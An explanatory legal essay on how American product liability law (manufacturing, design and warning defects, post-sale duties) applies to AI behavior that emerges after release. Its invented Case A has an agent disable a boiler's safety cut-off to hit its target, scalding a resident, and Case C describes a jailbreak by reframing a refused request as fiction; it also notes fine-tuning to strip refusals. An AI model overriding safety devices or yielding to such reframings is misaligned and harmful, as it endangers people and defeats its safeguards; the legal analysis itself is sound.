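# Product liability and AI behavior that appears only after release

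## What counts as a defect, and how a model's behavior can change after release

Product liability law holds those who make or sell a product responsible for harm that its defects cause. In the United States it is mainly state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* notes, and much of it comes from judges' decisions. The European Union's rules are set out in a 1985 directive and a 2024 directive that replaces it. Both bodies of law developed around physical goods such as cars, power tools and bottled drinks. An AI model, unlike those goods, can start to do new things after its maker has released it, often because someone else has added to it or altered it. Whether such behavior counts as a defect depends partly on how the law defines a defect and when the defect has to exist, and partly on what happened to the model between its release and the injury.

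### Who can sue, and for what

In the nineteenth century, an injured person could usually sue only a seller with whom they had a contract. *MacPherson v. Buick* changed that early in the twentieth century. Before that case, as Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, only the dealership could sue the carmaker over a defective car. Afterwards the driver could sue, and so could a pedestrian whom the car had injured. The range of possible defendants is wide too. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (Traynor, 1963), the plaintiff sued both the retailer and the manufacturer of a combination saw, drill and lathe. In broad terms, anyone whom a product harms can now claim against any party in the supply chain, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025).

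*MacPherson* allowed claims in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A plaintiff in negligence has to show what the maker did wrong, for instance that it skipped an inspection. Strict liability removes that burden. *Greenman* established it in California for manufacturers whose defective products injure someone. CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, a chapter of an open law textbook, reprints the passage. Two years after *Greenman*, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, put a similar rule into section 402A of its Restatement, a summary of American common law that courts often follow but need not. Under that section, a seller is liable even if it took all possible care.

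According to Sharkey, courts justified this demanding rule by reasoning that manufacturers can best prevent accidents, by testing products and tracking failures. Courts also reasoned that manufacturers can spread the cost of injuries through insurance or slightly higher prices, and that someone hurt by an exploding soda bottle has little hope of finding out what went wrong on the bottling line.

Strict liability still requires a defect. A torts textbook on Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed a car into a bicycle shop. As far as anyone knew, the car was working properly, so the shop's owners had no claim against the carmaker, even though they had been harmed.

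The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998) divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, which a plaintiff usually proves by pointing to a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction or warning about a foreseeable risk. Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. For design and warning defects, most American courts apply a reasonableness test that is close to negligence.

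### Why the law looks at the moment of sale

Both Restatements, printed together in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, tie the defect to a point in time. Under section 402A, the seller is liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Under the 1998 text, a product is defective if it has one of the three kinds of defect "at the time of sale or distribution". FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* counts eight sections of the 1998 text on defects present at the time of sale and three on liability for defects that did not exist then.

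A Texas case in the CALI chapter, *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), shows the rule at work. Tiburicio Ledesma bought a new pickup truck in March 1999. In June, with about 4,100 miles on the odometer, it hit two parked cars. Everyone agreed that the rear axle assembly had come apart. Ledesma's account was that it came apart first and caused the crash, and Ford's was that the crash tore it apart. The trial judge therefore asked the jury whether the truck had a manufacturing defect when it left Ford's possession, and whether that defect caused the accident. (The jury sided with Ledesma. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge's definition of a manufacturing defect was incomplete, but it kept the requirement that the defect exist when the product leaves the manufacturer.)

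The reasons for strict liability also explain this cut-off. They assume that the maker chooses the materials, runs the tests and can stop a bad unit from going out. A truck manufacturer largely loses that control once the truck leaves the factory. The owner may then overload it, repair it badly or wear it out, and without the cut-off the manufacturer would be liable for whatever owners did to the truck. The cut-off also gives a court something fixed to examine, such as the design drawings or another unit from the same production line.

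Courts have softened the rule in places, and some duties to warn continue after sale, but product liability is still largely based on the idea that a product's condition is fixed when it leaves the maker. AI models only partly fit that idea, and whether software is a product at all is a separate, unsettled question.

### How developers make and release models

Programmers write out the steps by which ordinary software turns an input into an output, but nobody writes those steps for a modern AI model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the model as a very large array of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts. The weights start out more or less random. The program feeds in the opening words of a sentence, say "The cat sat on a", compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights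 so that the next prediction will be slightly better. Repeating this over a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, produces a model that predicts likely continuations and can do little else.

Further training makes the model useful. The developer, meaning the company that trains and first releases the model, may supply examples of good answers, or reward the model for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. The same methods train the model to refuse dangerous requests. After this training, an engineer still cannot trace a given behavior to a line of code. The developer learns what the model does mostly by testing it, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, test results before release do not reliably predict how a system will perform, or what risks it will pose, in real use.

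The public normally uses a model as part of a larger system. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. A deployer (a company that builds a model into a service or uses it for a task) can put the same model into a very different system.

Developers release models in two main ways. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer can watch for suspicious use, cut off a customer and alter the model at any time. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a developer can release a closed model's weights later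 but cannot withdraw them once they are out. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the copies.

Both kinds of release differ from the ordinary case of Ledesma's truck. The developer of an open-weight model gives up more control than a carmaker, which can at least announce a recall and repair the vehicles that come in. A hosted model, by contrast, stays on the developer's machines and the customer receives only its answers, so it is not obvious which day should count as the time of sale or distribution.

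### Revealed, changed and unguarded behavior

A released model can begin to do new things for several reasons, and they differ in what has happened to the weights.

Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts, so that it can do more without any change to its weights. A model on its own can describe how to book a flight. If a program connects it to a web browser and feeds each page back to it, the same model may be able to book one. The gains can be large. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable AI systems wrote scaffolding for a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, without retraining it. The weaker model's score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.275 on average, and the best scaffold raised it from about 0.49 to 0.91.

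Calling this *revealed* behavior is mostly right, because the released weights were largely capable of it all along, but some of the competence sits in the scaffold. According to the paper, the scaffold's builder does the structural reasoning once, in advance, and the weaker model handles what is left. How much the builder contributes will vary from one system to the next.

Revealed behavior is a problem for developers because it is hard to find in advance. Ramakrishnan points out that a little scaffolding or further training can considerably improve a model's performance on a task, and that the most effective ways to draw out an ability may be discovered only after release. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) makes a related point in its title, that testing a model by itself is not enough to establish how it will behave in the setting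 where people use it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it better at legal questions or give it a certain tone. It changes the weights, although strictly speaking, as Ramakrishnan notes, it produces a new copy and leaves the original as it was. Customers can also fine-tune some hosted models through the developer's service, where the developer has a chance to notice a dangerous result and withdraw access. Behavior that appears after someone else has fine-tuned the model is *changed* behavior.

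People sometimes fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, and one such copy can spread to many users. Tse and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, so a company can weaken a safeguard it never thought about.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning adds an ability or only uncovers one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more reliable at something it could already do from training that extends what it can do. A better score after fine-tuning does not show which of these occurred. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for distinguishing teaching an ability from uncovering one, but leaves much of the measuring to later experiments. A developer who objects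 that somebody changed its model may therefore be right that the weights changed but wrong that the change created the ability. A court can more easily establish whether the weights are still the ones the developer released than where a dangerous ability came from, which may require expert evidence that does not yet exist in any settled form.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The user might present a forbidden request as part of a story, claim to be running an authorized safety test, or break the request into innocent-looking steps. The weights stay the same and the user adds no tools. The result is *unguarded* behavior, which the model was already capable of at release but which a safeguard failed to prevent. Revealed behavior also comes from an ability present at release, but the presence of a safeguard is likely to matter in court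 because it suggests that the developer had already seen the danger. Attention then shifts to how good the safeguard was. The boundary between jailbreaks and ordinary use is not perfectly sharp, since, according to Ramakrishnan, a model's protections may also degrade over the course of an interaction.

The fourth source of change is the developer itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes updating as a normal stage in a system's life. Developers collect feedback, fine-tune the model again and connect it to databases of recent facts, and its abilities can build up over successive rounds without repeating the expensive initial training. An update to a hosted model can reach every user at once, while an update to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it. Technically, an update may be just another round of fine-tuning, but in this case the developer is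 the one changing the product, and does so after the date as of which the law would normally assess it.

### Three cases

The following cases are invented.

**Case A.** An outside firm builds an agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, around a hosted model. The firm connects the agent to an apartment building's heating controls and gives it the target of keeping every apartment warm while using less fuel. A safety cut-off keeps shutting the boiler down when the water gets too hot. The agent has no instructions about the cut-off and disables it to meet the target, and scalding water injures a resident. The weights are unchanged since the developer released them, so the behavior is revealed. The developer and the firm are separate companies, in the roles that Gabison and Xian call model provider and agent provider, and the resident has no contract with either.

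**Case B.** A company downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on records of diet-coaching sessions to make it warm and persistent. Nothing in the records is dangerous. The finished app urges a user who reports dizzy spells to continue a severe fast, and the user is hospitalized. The original model recommends a doctor when given the same messages. The model's behavior has changed in a way that neither its original developer nor the company intended.

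**Case C.** A user asks a chatbot hosted by its developer for instructions that would help to hurt someone, and the chatbot refuses. The user recasts the request as a scene in a novel and tries several wordings until the chatbot gives a usable answer. The user then follows the instructions and injures a bystander who has never used the chatbot. The behavior is unguarded, and it led to the injury only through the act of a person who meant to do harm.

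None of these cases involves an update, but they differ in whether the developer could make one. The developers in Cases A and C still run their models and could have changed them the day before the injury or the day after. The developer in Case B has no access to the company's copy and may not know that it exists.

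## American tests for manufacturing and design defects

A person injured in Case A, B or C who sued in the United States would have to say what kind of defect the model had, because that largely determines what the person must prove. Many states closely follow the 1998 Restatement's definitions of manufacturing and design defects, while others keep older tests or combine them with the Restatement's.

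### Manufacturing defects and identical copies

Under section 2(a) of the 1998 Restatement, a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". The jury compares the product that caused the injury with the one the maker meant to produce, and does not have to decide whether the design was good.

In the case about Ledesma's truck, the trial judge described a defect as a condition that makes a product more dangerous than its ordinary user would expect. The Texas Supreme Court's decision, which CALI reprints, held that the jury also had to find that a U-bolt that helped hold the rear axle in place deviated from Ford's specifications or planned output. Otherwise, the court reasoned, jurors might treat a doubtful design as a manufacturing defect, and the plaintiff would avoid having to prove that there was a safer alternative,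 which Texas requires in design cases. The court also declined to treat a breakdown by itself as proof of a defect, although courts sometimes infer one from a malfunction.

Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (2025), a product also has a manufacturing defect if it differs "from other typical units of the same product line".

Neither comparison helps much with an AI model. Copying a file of weights produces the same numbers every time, so the copy that gave a harmful answer matches all the others. A file corrupted during download, or the wrong version loaded onto a server, would still be a manufacturing defect in the ordinary sense, but such errors have little to do with behavior that appears after release.

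A chatbot's output is usually partly random, so the same question may get a safe answer many times and a dangerous one once. A complaint about the dangerous answer is a complaint about the design, because the developer chose to build the product that way and every user faces the same odds. A plaintiff could still try to stretch the definition of a manufacturing defect by treating the dangerous answer as a defective unit.

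Most claims about a model's behavior will have to be claims about its design, because every copy departs from the developer's aims in the same way. A better argument for calling a harmful answer a manufacturing defect relies on the word "intended". A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests plainly intends it to refuse them, so a harmful answer departs from that intention. This argument has some force, since nobody drew up a blueprint for the weights and the developer's aims are the nearest thing to one. But carmakers don't intend their cars to roll over either, and a whole line of cars that tips too easily has a design problem. If any unwanted behavior counted as a departure from the intended design, the distinction that the Texas court was protecting would largely disappear.

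### What ordinary consumers expect

Section 402A of the older Restatement has a single rule for every kind of defect. The seller is liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". Many courts have taken this to mean more dangerous than an ordinary user, with ordinary knowledge of the product, would expect. Lawyers call this the consumer expectations test.

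Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, trace the consumer expectations test to an official comment on section 402A. The two law professors, who drafted the 1998 Restatement, criticize the test. They say the drafters of section 402A had in mind manufacturing defects and designs that fail at their own basic task. If a car's steering fails as the buyer drives away from the dealership, nobody needs an expert to say that the car fell short of the buyer's expectations. Twerski and Henderson think the test works badly when a product injures someone while doing exactly what its maker intended, because jurors then have only their own experience to go on and liability depends on what they call "the jury's whim".

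California has kept the consumer expectations test but limits it. According to the notes in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the judge first decides whether ordinary consumers can form minimum expectations about the product's safety in the circumstances of the accident. The test can cover a complicated product if it fails in a way that ordinary people would recognize as unsafe. The standard is what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, so the plaintiff's own surprise at being hurt is not enough. Where the test applies, the maker cannot defend the design with expert evidence that its benefits outweighed its risks, and what scientists knew about the danger is irrelevant.

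The rule about scientific knowledge could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might truthfully say that nobody in the field had seen a certain behavior before release. Under the consumer expectations test, that is no defense if ordinary people would have expected the product not to behave that way. A parent who does not know how a chatbot's filter works can still expect a homework helper not to encourage a child to self-harm. Everyday experience is less useful for deciding how long a model should resist a user determined to trick it, so a judge might well not let the jury apply the test in such a case.

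### The reasonable alternative design

Under section 2(b) of the 1998 Restatement, a product is defective in design if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and if leaving out that alternative "renders the product not reasonably safe". The plaintiff has to identify the alternative, show that the seller or someone earlier in the chain of distribution could have adopted it at an acceptable cost, and show that it would have prevented or reduced the injury. This is a form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the harm that a safer design would have prevented against the cost of that design and any usefulness the product would have lost.

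Twerski and Henderson say they wrote section 2(b) as a plain-language version of Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence. Under that formula, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < PL. They kept the word "negligence" out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability and might have rejected the whole project. Ramakrishnan argues that even the manufacturing defect and consumer expectations tests tend to work like inferences of negligence. On this view, the accident itself suggests that somebody was careless, and the law treats that inference as conclusive.

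The need for an alternative also stops juries from condemning whole categories of product. Twerski and Henderson give the example of alcoholic drinks. Taking out the alcohol would make them safer but destroy their value to the many people who drink without abusing them. A New York appeals court applied similar reasoning to cigarettes in 2008. The plaintiff argued that regular cigarettes were defective because lower-tar "light" cigarettes existed. The court dismissed the claim because it found that light cigarettes were no substitute for regular ones, so imposing liability would have meant treating a whole category of products as defective.

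Comment e, an official comment on section 2, leaves room for a narrow exception in which a court might find a product defective without any safer alternative if it is dangerous enough and has very little social value. Twerski and Henderson added the comment under pressure from critics and report that by 2009 no court had relied on it to impose liability. Iowa's highest court refused to apply it to a trampoline. One federal judge, in dissent, thought it might cover Black Talon bullets, which expose razor-sharp claws on impact.

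A general-purpose AI model has too many ordinary uses to fit this exception. A copy fine-tuned to plan crimes and sold for that purpose would come closer. Its seller could object that any safer version would defeat the product's purpose, as removing the alcohol would defeat the purpose of whisky, but comment e is meant for products whose purpose is not worth protecting.

### Differences between the states

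Scholars disagree about how many states require a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey writes that this demanding test "has not been widely adopted", although most courts use some form of risk-utility test. In a state-by-state review of the law up to early 2009, Twerski and Henderson counted twenty-five states whose decisions fairly clearly supported section 2(b). They argued that plaintiffs in the other states usually need proof of a safer design to reach a jury, unless the product simply malfunctioned.

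Twerski and Henderson were defending their own work, so their account calls for some caution. Still, the two accounts conflict less than they seem, because courts do not always describe their practice accurately. In 1997 Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected the requirement that plaintiffs prove an alternative design, in a case where the plaintiff had proved several. Twerski and Henderson could find no reported Connecticut plaintiff who had reached a jury in an ordinary design case without proof of an alternative design.

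Other states use different tests. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to adopt section 2(b) in 2008 but made consumer expectations one factor in a broader risk-utility balance. Nevada has long used the consumer expectations test, according to the court opinion in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*. A model jury instruction in *Products Liability Claims* (2025) shows that Massachusetts treats a design defect claim as one for breach of an implied warranty, which is a promise that the law reads into a sale. Courts in different states could therefore apply different tests to the same chatbot used in the same way.

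### Who has to prove what in California

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if it fails the consumer expectations test or if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Jury instruction 1204, reprinted in CLM's guide for litigators, *California Product Liability Resources*, covers the second test. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The plaintiff then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

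The instruction lists five factors for the jury to consider, and the judge may add others:

- The gravity of the potential harm. Wrong advice about houseplants and working instructions for a poison are very different risks, even if a model gives both equally often.
- The likelihood of the harm. For a chatbot this would depend on how often people make dangerous requests and how often they get usable answers.
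- The feasibility of a safer design at the time of manufacture. Evidence might include the safeguards that other developers were using when the model came out.
- The cost of the safer design, such as extra training or the computing power to check each message.
- The disadvantages of the safer design, which would include slower answers, lost abilities and refusals of harmless requests.

Benefits need not be practical. A California appeals court allowed the jury in a case about a BMW to consider the car's appearance, because much of a car's perceived benefit lies in how it looks. A developer could presumably make a similar argument about a chatbot's warmth or humor, even if those qualities also contributed to the injury.

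In a case about an industrial loader, an appeals court held that the trial judge had erred in instructing the jury on the defendant's burden of proof. Jurors would probably have read the judge's instruction as requiring the injured side to prove that the risks outweighed the benefits. Notes by the Judicial Council of California to a 2010 draft of Instruction 1204 cite this decision, along with another under which the plaintiff does not have to prove that a feasible alternative design exists. Instruction 1204 is still in use, and the July supplement from the Judicial Council of California (2026) changes none of the product liability instructions.

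In AI cases, the burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the test. Under section 2(b), an injured person has to identify a safer way to build the model, which probably means hiring experts and fighting to get the developer's training and testing records. In California, the developer, which already has those records, has to justify the design it chose.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer runs a hosted chatbot that holds a billion conversations a year. It has no filter for dangerous requests, and an injured person argues that it should have had one. The filter would cost $0.0005 per conversation to run, or $500,000 in total. It would wrongly refuse 0.3% of conversations, or 3 million, and each wrongful refusal would cost users $0.10, or $300,000 in total. It would prevent six injuries, each valued at $1 million.

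| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the filter | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Loss from wrong refusals | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total cost | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Value of injuries prevented | $6,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Benefit minus cost | $5,200,000 | −$300,000 |

For the hosted model, the $800,000 filter would prevent $6 million of harm, so leaving it out looks like a design defect. Even if the filter prevented only one injury, it would be worth slightly more than it cost.

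Suppose instead that the developer publishes the weights, and that the filter would be a separate program in the download. Most people would leave it on, so the costs would stay about the same, although users rather than the developer would pay for the computing. The few people who mean to do harm would remove it, so it would prevent only $500,000 in injuries. The filter would then cost $300,000 more than it saves, and on these figures its absence is not a defect. It would have to prevent about 13% of the original $6 million in harm to break even, but it would prevent only about 8%.

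The developer could still lose, because the injured person can propose a different alternative. That alternative might be to leave certain material out of the training data, train the model so that its refusals are harder to remove, or keep the weights on the developer's own computers. The jury would then have to weigh the costs and benefits of that alternative.

Keeping the weights private is the hardest of these to fit into the test. People choose open-weight models because they can run and change them, so the developer could argue that a hosted model is no more a substitute for an open one than a light cigarette is for a regular one. A court might also treat publishing the weights as the developer's conduct rather than part of the product's design. More fundamentally, product liability covers commercial sellers and distributors, and Ramakrishnan thinks it almost certainly does not apply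 when a developer releases weights without a commercial motive.

The figures in real cases will not be this tidy. The experts would probably argue most about how many injuries the filter would have prevented, and the result depends heavily on that number.

### Behavior that appears after the sale

Section 2(b) and instruction 1204 both apply to the product as its maker sold it, yet they can cover behavior that nobody saw until later. A ladder with a weak rung is defective on the day of sale, even if the rung holds for two years until a heavier person steps on it. The ladder had a disposition from the start, meaning a tendency to fail under certain conditions, and the heavier person only supplied those conditions. A model's weights can carry a disposition in the same way. Suppose a model, as released, would override a safety device whenever someone gave it the controls. A customer who connects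 it to a boiler a year later exposes a tendency that the model already had at release.

A safer design must also have existed at the time of sale. Under instruction 1204, the jury considers what was feasible at the time of manufacture, so a training method invented a year after release should not count against the developer.

Under section 2(b), the risk must also have been foreseeable. According to Twerski and Henderson, most American courts do not hold sellers responsible for information that was unavailable at the time of sale, while a small minority judge the design using the knowledge available at trial. In most states, a developer therefore has a defense if nobody could have known about the tendency when it released the model.

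The strength of that defense will depend on how precisely the court describes the risk. Perhaps nobody predicted that an agent would disable a boiler's cut-off, but many people could have predicted that an agent with a target might remove whatever kept it from meeting that target. This favors the plaintiff, because courts in injury cases usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

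The date of distribution is harder to identify for hosted models. If a court treated each day's service as a new distribution, it could consider everything the developer had learned, and every safeguard that had become available, by the day of the injury. The cut-off for a downloaded model would be much earlier. It is unclear whether courts will accept this reasoning.

### The tests applied to the three cases

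In Case A, where the agent disables the boiler's safety cut-off, a manufacturing claim fails because the agent's weights are identical to those in every other copy. A design claim against the firm that built the agent is much stronger. The firm could have blocked the agent from changing the cut-off, probably at almost no cost, and scalding is a serious injury. The consumer expectations test may also support the design claim, since people who know nothing about AI still expect a heating system not to scald them. The resident did not buy the agent, but in California a product's users include anyone whose injury was reasonably foreseeable.

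The claim against the model's developer is harder to prove. The resident might propose training the model not to change safety devices without authorization. Because nobody has altered the weights, the tendency was probably present at release, although the firm's scaffolding may have contributed to it. The resident would still have to show that such training was available at the time and would not have ruined the model for other work. The firm's cheap fix does not automatically excuse the developer, but a jury might think the safeguard belonged in the agent, and separate rules on components would also apply. The consumer expectations test is less useful against the developer, whose direct customers mostly build software. For products with a specialized group of users, California courts may allow expert evidence about what those users expect.

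A manufacturing claim against the developer looks weak in Case B. The diet company's copy does differ from other copies of the model, but the company's own fine-tuning caused the difference after the developer had released the weights. A design claim against the company looks good. The company could have added training examples in which the coach tells an unwell user to stop fasting and see a doctor. An ordinary user would also expect a diet coach not to recommend more fasting to someone with dizzy spells.

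The original developer is in a better position. Its model recommended seeing a doctor, so the disposition to urge a longer fast was not there at release. The user would have to argue instead that the defect was safety training so fragile that harmless fine-tuning could undo it. That risk is now hard to call unforeseeable, given Tse and colleagues' findings about common, harmless data. The user would also have to show that an alternative training method was available at release, would have survived this company's fine-tuning and did not cost too much. If there was none, the claim fails under section 2(b). In California the developer would have to justify its design, but the lack of a sturdier method would be strong evidence in its favor. Rules about altered products would give it another defense.

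Case C is closest to the worked example because the developer hosts the chatbot and the user cannot remove a filter. The bystander might propose a filter that checks the whole conversation and detects the refused request when the user rephrases it as a scene in a novel. Under section 2(b), showing that this filter works well on average may not be enough, because it must have been likely to prevent this particular injury. A filter that catches most disguised requests could still have missed the wording that worked. In California, the bystander would only have to show that the existing design was a substantial factor in the injury before the burden moved to the developer. The developer would also argue that the user deliberately misused the chatbot.

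The chatbot's first refusal is evidence that the developer took the danger seriously, but it also makes it harder for the developer to argue that nobody could have foreseen that danger. The consumer expectations test probably adds little, unless the developer's advertising raised expectations. In Illinois, for example, a jury weighing risks and benefits can consider what a company's marketing led people to expect, so a developer that promoted its chatbot as impossible to trick would be in a weaker position than one that admitted its safeguards could fail.

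## American duties to warn, before and after sale

A plaintiff who cannot show that a safer model was possible may still be able to argue that the developer should have warned about the one it released. A warning takes little effort to write, and the plaintiff does not have to prove that a different training method would have worked. Warning claims can also cover the period after sale, because many states require a seller that later learns of a danger to tell its customers.

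### Warning defects at the time of sale

Under section 2(c) of the 1998 Restatement, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (Steenson, 1998) traces this rule, like the rule on design defects, to negligence. The plaintiff must also show that a proper warning would probably have prevented the injury.

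Foreseeable risks include those from uses the maker never intended. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a man was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car. The federal judge noted that New Hampshire requires manufacturers to warn about all reasonably foreseeable uses, and there was evidence that people often rode on the backs of golf cars. People ask chatbots for medical advice, connect them to equipment and try to trick them, so a developer would struggle to argue that any of these uses was unforeseeable.

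Sellers generally do not have to warn about dangers that users know or should know about. When a warning is required, it must reach someone who can act on it. One golf car, for example, had a dashboard decal telling drivers not to let anyone ride on the back, but a person standing there would not have seen it.

A warning does not excuse a bad design. Sections 2(b) and 2(c) describe separate defects, and a product can have either one. According to an official comment on section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk in place. People overlook, forget or ignore warnings. A developer that could cheaply add an effective filter therefore cannot rely on a warning in its terms of use instead.

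### Abilities that nobody has found

A developer cannot give a specific warning about an ability that nobody has found. Another comment on section 2 reflects this limit by requiring the plaintiff to show that manufacturers in the field knew, or should have known, about the risk.

Much then depends on what a developer should have known. The same comment treats sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed, so failing to test is not a defense. Nobody has settled how much testing is reasonable for a model that people can connect to almost anything.

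Whether a risk counts as foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, is leading the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. In *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, a 2026 Consumer Finance Monitor podcast, he takes the usual approach in injury cases, where it is enough to foresee the general kind of risk. He accepts that some emergent behavior will be unforeseeable, and adds that some human behavior is too.

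Developers might rely on a general statement that new abilities may appear after release. Deployers would learn from it that old test results may not hold once they add new tools, but not what to avoid. A developer could instead warn that agents built on the model have switched off safety devices to reach a target, and that deployers should therefore keep agents from accessing those devices. If the developer knew this and published only the general statement, its warning would probably be inadequate.

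Twerski and Henderson have proposed requiring plaintiffs in warning cases to offer a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review recent scholarship. A plaintiff could easily do this if the developer had seen the behavior or should have found it. If nobody could have found it, the plaintiff could write the warning only with hindsight, and a general warning may have been the best one available.

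A rule based on what developers know can also discourage them from learning about risks. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Treating developers as if they knew what reasonable tests would show reduces this problem but does not remove it. The most worrying abilities may show up only in unusually thorough testing, and a developer that tests more than the ordinary standard requires creates evidence of its own knowledge.

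### Warnings to deployers

Developers usually release each major model with a document, often called a model card or system card, that describes the tests they ran and the weaknesses they found. This document can serve as a warning to deployers if it states the danger clearly and they are likely to read it before they build anything. A single sentence deep in a long technical report may help a deployer no more than the dashboard decal helped the man on the back of the golf car.

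Geistfeld notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose the safety measures they use for their powerful models. Those disclosures should help courts learn what is normal in the industry, but they may not cover what a company should do when it connects a model to a boiler.

A developer often has no direct contact with the people who use a deployer's service. American law has no single rule on when a seller may leave the warning to an intermediary. Under a comment on section 2, the seller may do so when it is reasonable, which depends on how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether the seller could feasibly warn users itself. In *Hill v. Wilmington Chemical* (1968), a Minnesota case that Steenson discusses, the maker of an ingredient did not have to warn consumers. Its customer made and packaged the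 finished product, knew about the danger and put a warning label on it.

By that reasoning, a developer can usually rely on a software company to warn its users if the company understands the risk and controls what those users see. The developer has less reason to rely on a small business that bought a ready-made tool and has never tested a model. It also cannot safely rely on a deployer that it knows is ignoring the warning.

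Sharkey suggests that a developer's duty may extend to changes other people make to its product. For example, a developer that learns people are fine-tuning its image generator to make sexual deepfakes of children may have to warn about this or build safeguards. A warning would do little here, because the people doing the fine-tuning already know what they are making.

### The duty to warn after sale

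Twerski and Henderson once called the duty to warn after sale a "monster duty", according to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), partly because it has no time limit. Section 10 of the 1998 Restatement, which they helped to draft, keeps the duty narrow. A seller is liable for failing to warn after sale only if a reasonable person in its position would have given the warning, which requires all four of these conditions:

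1. The seller is aware of a substantial risk of harm from the product, or ought to be.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and the people who receive it can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The duty to warn after sale can apply even if the product was not defective when sold. *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof, 2019), a study of products that their makers can alter over the internet, reports that more than thirty states have adopted some version of this duty.

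The Minnesota Supreme Court adopted section 10 in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018). McMillan Electric had made the motors for about 66,000 home ventilators, one of which caught fire in 2012, sixteen years after a contractor installed it. By then McMillan knew of about ten other fires, and it conceded that the harm was serious. The court held that McMillan still had no duty to warn the homeowners, because its only customer was the company that assembled the ventilators, and it had no record of the owners or effective way to reach them. The assembler also knew about the fires and was already warning owners in Canada.

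In an earlier case, *Hodder v. Goodyear*, the same court had imposed a duty to warn about truck wheel rims that sometimes exploded. Goodyear had known about the danger for decades, and after it stopped making the rims, it kept advertising them and selling tires for them. The court also treated the fact that Goodyear had issued some warnings as a reason to impose the duty, but it dropped that factor in 2018 because it could encourage companies to say nothing.

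### Hosted and open-weight models under section 10

Hosting a model gives its developer more ways to learn about a risk, which is the first condition. Smith's *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2015) argues that information flowing back from a product makes more of its dangers foreseeable, at least before the injury if not at the design stage. A drone maker with location data, for example, might know that one of its drones regularly flies over a school. The developer of a hosted model may similarly see the same dangerous pattern across many customers, unless it has promised not to keep or read their conversations. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely mostly on outside research, news reports and complaints.

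Either kind of developer may have to keep testing after release. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle*, an intrauterine device case that Steenson discusses, a federal court recognized a continuing duty to test, but only in special cases and only when the manufacturer has credible information about a danger. Sharkey argues more broadly that AI developers cannot test their models before release and then ignore risks that emerge in use. She compares them to drug companies, which must monitor their products after sale, although federal law already imposes the duty in that field.

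Under the second condition, a hosted model's developer can usually identify its direct customers from their accounts. It may not know who uses a customer's app, and it cannot identify every bystander. An open-weight model's developer may have a list of people who registered to download the weights, but copies can pass between people. A developer without such a list looks much like McMillan.

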